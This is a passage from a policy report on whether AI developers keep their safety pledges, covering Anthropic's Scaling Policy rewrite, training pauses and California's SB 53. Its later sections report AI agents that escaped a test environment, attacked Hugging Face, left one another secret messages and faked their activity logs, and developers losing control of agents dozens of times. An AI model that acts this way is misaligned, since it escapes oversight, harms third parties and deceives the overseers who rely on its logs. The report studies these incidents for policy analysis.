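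When The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for its Deep Think update, a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done "additional safety evaluations" and that these supported the launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that for those seven days the public was using a frontier model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

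Google's first reply is unconvincing even if accurate, because the rule concerns what an update can do, and an update can greatly improve performance without changing the underlying model. However, the jump in the score overstates the change, because the score of a mode that reasons at length is being compared with that of the ordinary model. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline.

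Google's second reply matters more because the wording Gallagher quotes requires evaluations, while she asked whether Google had published them. If Google ran adequate tests before the launch, it may have kept its rule while giving the public a misleading picture of which tests applied. This is therefore the weakest of the three cases as evidence of a broken promise. It is also the best example of how little outsiders can verify, since nobody outside Google can tell whether the tests were adequate without seeing the results.

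### Whether cheap promises did better

Developers who keep promises only when convenient should keep burdensome ones less often, while the burden should make little difference to developers who act out of conviction. No one has measured how burdensome each promise is, so the order in the table is a rough judgment. The figures for 16 companies come from Wang and colleagues, and the figure for 20 companies concerns the Seoul commitments.

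| Promise | Likely cost | Companies shown to have kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | None, since this advertises it | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum on AI safety | Very low | 16 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand AI | Low | 0 of 16 |
| Publish a safety framework | Low if the text is vague | 12 of 20 |
| Publish safety evaluations | Staff time, possible bad publicity | 5 of 16 |
| Red-team for every listed risk | Specialist staff and time | 2 of 16 |
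| Run a program against insider threats | Monitoring staff, slower research | 1 or 2 of 16 |

Companies did best on the cheapest promises and had a poor record on the most expensive, but cost explains the results in between less well. Helping citizens understand AI would cost a company like Google almost nothing, yet no company earned the point for it. Eight signatories of the Seoul commitments didn't publish even a vague document. Companies had their own reasons to keep the two promises with the best results. Describing a model's abilities attracts customers, and all 16 companies satisfied the other promise by joining a consortium that the US government had set up.

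Cost is also hard to separate from secrecy and relevance as an explanation for low scores on weight security. Companies have good reasons to say little about how they guard against insiders, and some signatories barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect. But having few weights to protect doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the six forum members all develop major models and still averaged 44 percent on weight security, compared with 81 percent on public reporting. Secrecy could explain much of that gap, and scores based on what companies disclose can't rule that out.

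The most expensive promise is to hold back a finished model, and the scorecards barely cover it because a developer has to keep it only when a model crosses a threshold. Grok Code Fast 1 unambiguously crossed a limit that xAI had set in advance. The company could have delayed the release, which would have counted as costly compliance, but it didn't. Its later models show much less about its willingness to make sacrifices, because a model that scores 27 percent is within the limit and can go on sale without one.

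OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" without proof is the best evidence that developers accept their safety rules. The company accepted safeguards on a product it wanted to sell, although its own tests had not clearly shown that they were required. But it could still release the model on time, so this was a much smaller sacrifice than xAI's rule required.

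## When AI developers rewrite their commitments and when they pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy before the company had to keep or break that commitment. Later that year, however, Anthropic and OpenAI held back models or stopped training when no law required them to.

### From a duty to pause to a list of recommendations

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), tiers of safeguards against misuse and theft. More capable models needed a higher tier. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this commitment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the 2026 rewrite.

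Anthropic's commitment always had an exception for competitors' behavior, which the company widened over time. Williams and Freund trace the exception's early history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organization.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | Role of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Anthropic might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
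| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or release | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general duty to pause | Anthropic must delay only if it is clearly ahead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "Strongly consider" pausing | Same as 3.0 |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turned the most demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it still promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless,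 whereas now it begins with weaker ones and will tighten them if rivals are careful or far behind.

An appendix lists two cases in which competitors' conduct obliges Anthropic to delay. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it must do at least as well as they have. Anthropic also promises to try to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable or lower, but it does not commit to delaying anything to do so.

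Neither duty applies if several developers are about equally advanced and one of them is careless, which is the most likely situation in a close race. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the second duty. Anthropic also judges for itself what its competitors are doing, and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

The term "highly capable" limits the duties further. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model met the definition if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.4, Anthropic explained that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. If AI doubled researchers' output while other sources of progress declined enough to keep the overall pace unchanged, Anthropic would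 have automated a great deal of research without triggering either duty.

Other changes since February have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of its directors, request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. It has also stated more clearly that it may pause in other circumstances. That expresses an intention, but a company could always pause whether or not its policy said so.

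### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The developer that paused would get the lowest payoff in the repeated game described earlier, and the public would be no safer.

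However, Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the commitment because it expected rivals to force the choice, which makes the rewrite an unusual kind of contingent compliance, based on a forecast of what others would do. The forecast may be right, but outsiders can't check it as they could check whether a rival had released an unsafe model.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave more reasons. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The federal government had also done little about AI safety. And the highest tiers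 of safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND considers its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 standard with a reasonable burden, and it has kept that promise. It withdrew the promises that might have been far more burdensome. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow treaties. Anthropic could have kept its stricter tiers on paper by defining them weakly enough to meet easily, but it says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

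Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says the old thresholds made him feel pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed a higher threshold, it could have been required to stop, at great cost and with little visible benefit to the public.

The timing gives this explanation some support. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Had the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own aims. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold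 and the requirement to make that case.

Anthropic may have removed the rule because it was distorting the company's judgment or, less charitably, because it was about to constrain the company. Both could be true. In Anthropic's favor, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it released the previous model, even though it had not declared the threshold crossed.

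### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky defends the rewrite as the correction of a design mistake. He argues that nobody can predict which commitments will make sense for a technology that changes this fast, so a binding promise may push staff towards the wrong safeguards or lead them to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. He thinks the old policy worked best when its targets were hard but achievable. To meet ASL-3, several departments had to cooperate on filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, and he doubts that they would have done so without the policy. The goals for higher tiers were too remote to have this effect.

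He also disagrees with the usual view that today's developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies just behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, the duties in the appendix that depend on careful competitors will rarely apply.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance but accuses it of breaking promises that people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted this could not have read the policy. Another critic, Oliver Habryka, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even when it was tempted to break them. Mowshowitz expects the reversal to make agreements harder to reach among developers and between developers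 and governments.

Williams and Freund take a position between the two. They observe that the exception for competitors made every commitment conditional in principle, but that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding. They think Anthropic had three options. It could pause when the time came and fall behind. It could keep the promise and later use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they prefer. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

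Karnofsky and Mowshowitz are partly answering different questions. The rewrite may have been sensible, and people may still be right to trust Anthropic's next promise less. A promise is useful to outsiders if it still holds when keeping it hurts the company, and Anthropic has shown that it will reconsider at that point.

Anthropic's record looks worse when judged by its 2023 text, as suggested earlier, than by whatever text was in force at the time. It originally committed to define the tests for each tier by the time it developed models of the tier below. It withdrew this commitment in March 2025, calling it unnecessarily complex. Two months later it activated ASL-3 safeguards, and in February 2026 it still described the higher tiers as largely undefined. Anthropic therefore probably missed its original commitment, although it did nothing wrong under the current text.

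Anthropic also relaxed its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, the same month it began applying ASL-3 safeguards. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, who Anthropic said added little to the dangers it was meant to address. In a similar but trivial case in 2024, the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six.

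The new policy relies on public goals that Anthropic does not consider binding, and the early results are good. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed a system for finding weaknesses in its weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal required the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. Finishing early supports Karnofsky's view that achievable targets motivate staff. But Anthropic chose a goal it thought it could reach and judged its own success, so the result is weak evidence that it would keep promises that conflict with its business.

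### Other developers' exceptions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has a competitor clause. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) describes it as letting the company lower its safety requirements if a rival releases first. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google was vaguer in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

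OpenAI's clause is the easiest of the three for outsiders to monitor, because a rival has to release a model before OpenAI can invoke the clause. But together the clauses create a risk that none creates alone. If another company released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all cite the release as a reason to relax their own rules, and each company that did so would give the others a further reason to follow.

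In July 2026, *Here & Now*, a radio program from NPR and the Boston station WBUR, covered a review that found AI companies weakening their safety commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) attributes the review to the Future of Life Institute, so the review is the AI Safety Index discussed earlier. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the same review, so these news reports do not independently confirm the institute's finding.

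The finding that four companies weakened or dropped their pause pledges is well supported in Anthropic's case, because the texts are public. One of the reviewers, Stuart Russell, made a stronger claim. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Version 3.0 would permit Anthropic to do this, but it isn't a plan to do so. Anthropic must publish a report explaining why a model's benefits justify its risks, and its board and the Trust must approve if its case depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too.

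The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before most of the pauses described below. It did record that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed, within days of each other, having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. Every proposal required several companies in several countries to stop together on terms that each could verify. None of the three offered to pause first or defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. That vagueness counts against them under the test for contingent compliance suggested earlier.

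### Restraint that no law required

Anthropic accepted a large commercial loss in early 2026, around the time it was weakening its pause commitment. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of its model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Future of Life Institute reports that the company lost the contract. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then blacklisted Anthropic and that a federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August. Anthropic may also have been protecting its reputation with staff and customers, but fear of a regulator is hard to accept as an explanation, since the company was defying the government. However, the refusal limited what a customer could do and did not require Anthropic to fall behind in the race to build better models.

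In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations, so that they could use its unusual hacking ability to secure their own software. The Future of Life Institute says the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser. Epoch AI was more cautious in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), finding that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The public first got a model of the same class in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with extra safeguards.

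The Responsible Scaling Policy can't explain the decision to restrict Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had removed the policy's references to cyber operations in February. The decision is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up sales when they see a serious danger, but not that they keep rules. They also had other reasons to restrict the model, since criminals using it could have exposed the company to lawsuits and a political backlash. A restricted release also advertises a model's power while leaving the company free to sell it later.

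Government intervention makes later restrictions harder to interpret. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. Neither company chose its restriction freely. From then on, any developer deciding whether to hold back a model also had reason to think officials might restrict it if the developer didn't.

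**OpenAI's training pause, August 2026.** *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026) reports that on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Voss says OpenAI paused because researchers rated a model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" under the company's Preparedness Framework. If so, it would be a rare case of a developer stopping work because of its own published rule. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only a month earlier, which would have given the company a strong reason to pause regardless of its framework. Without confirmation from OpenAI, Voss's explanation is weak evidence that the rule caused the pause.

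The cause of OpenAI's second pause, in September 2026, is clearer. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI explained that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

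OpenAI's pause meant giving up 11 days of its most valuable work, but incidents, liability and politics are enough to explain it. A factory owner would stop a production line after a second accident even if no safety policy required it. The July break-in eventually brought OpenAI lawsuits, and another could have brought more. The politics also favored caution. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described an escalating debate about slowing AI down and talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body to test models before release. The companies signed the White House accord on September 29, while the pause was still in force.

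**Anthropic's delay, November 2026.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first main stage of building one, by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which Eadicicco (2026) reported on in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

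Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses does not apply here. But the timing suggests that part of the package required little sacrifice. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows it introduced two new models on November 9 and began presenting its planned share offering to investors the next day. Pausing releases three weeks later hurt its business less than it would have if its products had been out of date. The share offering could have influenced the decision in either direction, since investors dislike scandals but want growth.

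Anthropic's own policy may have played a part. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* story, reports that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy by November 19. The policy's appendix could have required a delay, but only if Anthropic had concluded that it had a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up.

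The delay will probably do little to slow the technology. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate supports Anthropic's argument that one company's restraint does little for everyone's safety.

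The cost to Anthropic could be large even if the benefit to the world was small. Gallagher's figure from earlier in the year implies revenue of roughly $385 million a week. If the next model would have increased Anthropic's profit by 1 percent of revenue, a six-week delay would cost about $23 million. At 10 percent, it would cost about $231 million. Either sum is far more than SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, so fear of that fine is a poor explanation for the delay.

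Mowshowitz wrote after the February rewrite that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. The six-week delay is the closest it has come to that. The delay will be more informative in January if the security work is unfinished and a competitor has just released a stronger model, because Anthropic will then have to decide whether to keep waiting.

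## What happened when laws required developers to follow their own frameworks

No law made Anthropic or OpenAI pause. Since January 1, 2026, though, California's SB 53 has prohibited large developers from departing from the safety frameworks they publish. The law has led developers to write new documents, but it did not cover the best-known AI incident of its first year. When California sued OpenAI over that incident, it relied on older, more general laws.

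### What the laws require

SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Any company that trains such a model must publish a short report when it releases the model, tell the state about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

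Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a framework, and summarize their risk assessments in each release report. Normally every three months, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The penalty clause applies only to these large companies, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but owes no fine under it.

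The threshold of 10^26 operations may already leave out important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train. The law applies to a company once it has begun training one model above the threshold, but the company's framework and release reports have to cover only models above the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition.

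New York's RAISE Act takes effect on that day too. When Governor Hochul signed it, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee them. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three state laws together as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

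The EU's AI Act relies less on a company's promises. Since August 2, 2025, companies offering models that pose "systemic risk" have been legally required to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Signing the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. Most leading developers signed at least the code's safety chapter, though Meta declined. Signatories write a framework and choose their own risk tiers, much as they do in California. But the European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it.

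| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Who can seek or impose penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
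| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for signatories, depending on the harm |

A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, the Commission had been able to impose such fines for only four months by December 2026.

### Rules whose content the company writes

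*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains why the state trusts developers to design their own risk management while public bodies verify their claims. Developers have much of the technical knowledge, and legislators who act too early may lock in the wrong rules.

SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as danger thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased models. But the law sets no threshold of its own, and no official can reject a weak framework. The law also doesn't require outside audits. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required them, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry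 lobbying had weakened SB 53 too.

Employees could reveal breaches that officials can't see, but SB 53 protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) describes how late amendments narrowed eligibility to this group. An engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

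Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published for SB 53, shows how much freedom the law gives developers. Gallagher calls the result a dual-track system, in which Anthropic's detailed commitments are in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the document the state can enforce is vague. The compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because the framework was designed to be easy to comply with.

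Anthropic gave a different account when it published the framework in December 2025, saying that much of it came from practices the company had followed for years. It said the new framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would still describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping its voluntary policy separate from the framework that California can enforce. Lawyers would delete many ambitious goals if each one could lead to a penalty, and a voluntary policy may preserve them. But California can't enforce those goals, and they are the ones most likely to require a sacrifice.

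If Anthropic had filed its Responsible Scaling Policy under SB 53, it could still have removed the commitment to pause in February 2026, because SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks. But the policy's remaining commitments would have become legally enforceable. For example, the state could have sought a penalty if Anthropic had then neglected its ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft.

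The policy analyst Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has defended the law's flexibility. According to Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. Anthropic's experience with its quick biology tests supports his argument. If the law had required such tests, every developer would have had to keep running them after they stopped being informative.

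Gallagher agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but she does not think the companies should either. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit board writes the standards, and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar body for AI could update the rules quickly without letting each developer choose its own. Its job would be harder than the accounting board's, because researchers still disagree about how to measure many dangerous capabilities.

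### An incident outside the law

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident itself rather than leaving the definition to developers, and that definition proved too narrow within seven months of the law taking effect. On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

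Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law arguably did not apply. It recognizes four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
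- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring.

Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face attack might meet some of these conditions but doubted it met all of them.

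When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local reports that METR's investigation, published in late August, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make it easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI, but they don't settle whether the attack demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet. They also point out that the law makes reporting depend on how serious an incident is, even though officials need a report to judge that.

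New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws have the same gap. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill's mandatory audits would at least have given outsiders another chance to notice weak monitoring.

The gap partly supports Ball's argument, since the legislature wrote a specific definition that quickly became inadequate. But it does not mean that developers should decide what to report. Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency a narrow power to revise the reporting rules, which would keep the rules flexible while a public body still decides what must be reported.

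OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor unreleased models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed.

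This might show that the attack changed what OpenAI's leaders believe. The position would also have been useful to a company under investigation, and an amendment would put its competitors under the same duty. A contingent complier would be expected to support a stricter rule for everyone, but OpenAI gave up nothing by asking for one. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to arrange.

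### California's suit against OpenAI

In a complaint filed on November 16, 2026, the California Attorney General alleged that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how it tests experimental models. According to the state, OpenAI said that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and used environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage.

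The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed testing environment, deliberately left out or removed the protections that its public models have, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state treats this as evidence of serious gaps in monitoring.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI also admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (*Fortune*, October 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by October 16. The two figures may not be comparable, because one published case could involve several losses of control and many of the unpublished ones may have been trivial. The state says it can't find out because OpenAI refused to give details of all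 the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

The complaint's title page cites only the general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. But the state seeks the general law's penalties of $2,500 per violation, not SB 53's $1 million. Suing under SB 53 for a failure to report would have been awkward after a state official had testified that the attack fell below the law's threshold.

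A claim that OpenAI broke its own framework would have fit SB 53 better. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of failing to set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. If SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow that framework, the failure could itself have violated the law.

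The older laws let the state seek more than money, while SB 53's penalty clause mentions only fines. The state is asking for the surrender of profits, an injunction, and the abatement of the alleged nuisance, which means OpenAI would have to remove the danger to the public.

If the state proved its allegations, the amount OpenAI would pay would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted one violation for every customer who received a misleading assurance, and there were a million such customers, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

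OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, but Pusateri said the company takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

Pusateri has a point about other developers, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after OpenAI did. His objection concerns consistency, one of the six facets of procedural justice. If OpenAI's leaders share it, the suit could make them respect the state less while making another incident more expensive. But similar breakouts at other companies have no bearing on the allegation that OpenAI described its testing as safer than it was.

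Other states are also using their existing powers. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, contending that it had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company about the Hugging Face attack in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Developers deciding how careful to be therefore have to consider legal risks beyond the penalties in AI statutes.

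### The threat of federal pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt, or override, the state laws, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. On March 20, 2026, the White House recommended pre-empting state AI laws, but Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification to replace them. If Congress had adopted those recommendations unchanged, American developers could have lost the legal duty to follow their own frameworks.

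By July a bipartisan group of legislators had introduced a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, which would make developers of leading models disclose risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 therefore remained in force, and New York's law was due to take effect in January.

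SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services allow developers to follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rule would also violate SB 53. The arrangement would avoid duplicate reports without removing the state's power to act.

### Whether conduct or disclosure changed

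SB 53 clearly changed what some developers published. Anthropic and xAI both wrote frameworks to comply with it. There is much less evidence that the law changed how any company built or released a model.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Google's Deep Think update and Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause all came in February 2026, the second month SB 53 was in effect. These events don't suggest that developers had become more cautious about their frameworks, though there might have been more such cases without the law. If OpenAI's critics read the Preparedness Framework correctly, and if SB 53 required OpenAI to follow it, the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke state law as well as the framework. California's November suit concerns the security incidents, so the court may never decide whether the release was illegal.

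Developers disclosed many more incidents from July onward, but SB 53 does not explain the increase well. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been breached, and OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later. Because the victim had already gone public, OpenAI had a strong reason to give its own account. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own within days. The state's reporting rule did not cover any of the three developers' incidents.

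These voluntary disclosures were incomplete. In early September, Reuters tied OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had not disclosed it. Developers may be fairly open about incidents that are likely to become public anyway, but less open about those nobody has noticed. A reporting duty would be most useful for unnoticed incidents, but SB 53's definition excludes most of them.

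The law may have had effects that the public can't see. Developers send summaries of internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and these are exempt from California's public records law. A company could have improved its monitoring because it had to write such a summary. Outside researchers probably can't tell, since even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

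Researchers also lack a good comparison group. SB 53 applied to every large frontier developer from the same day, and the companies it leaves out are too small or too far behind the frontier to show what the others would have done without the law. New York's law offers a modest test because it will add a shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties for repeated violations to duties the same companies already have in California. If they report incidents sooner in 2027, or publish vaguer frameworks, New York's law and California's suit against OpenAI would both be possible causes.

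From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first summary could contain none, since even the Hugging Face attack did not qualify as one. Readers could not tell from a count of zero whether developers had become safer or just had no incidents they were required to report.

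## Outside auditors and evaluators as a substitute for a regulator

The six signatories of the White House accord agreed to let outsiders check their safety controls. If those outsiders could get companies to keep their promises, they might do part of a regulator's job without a new law.

### How an outside check could make a promise hold

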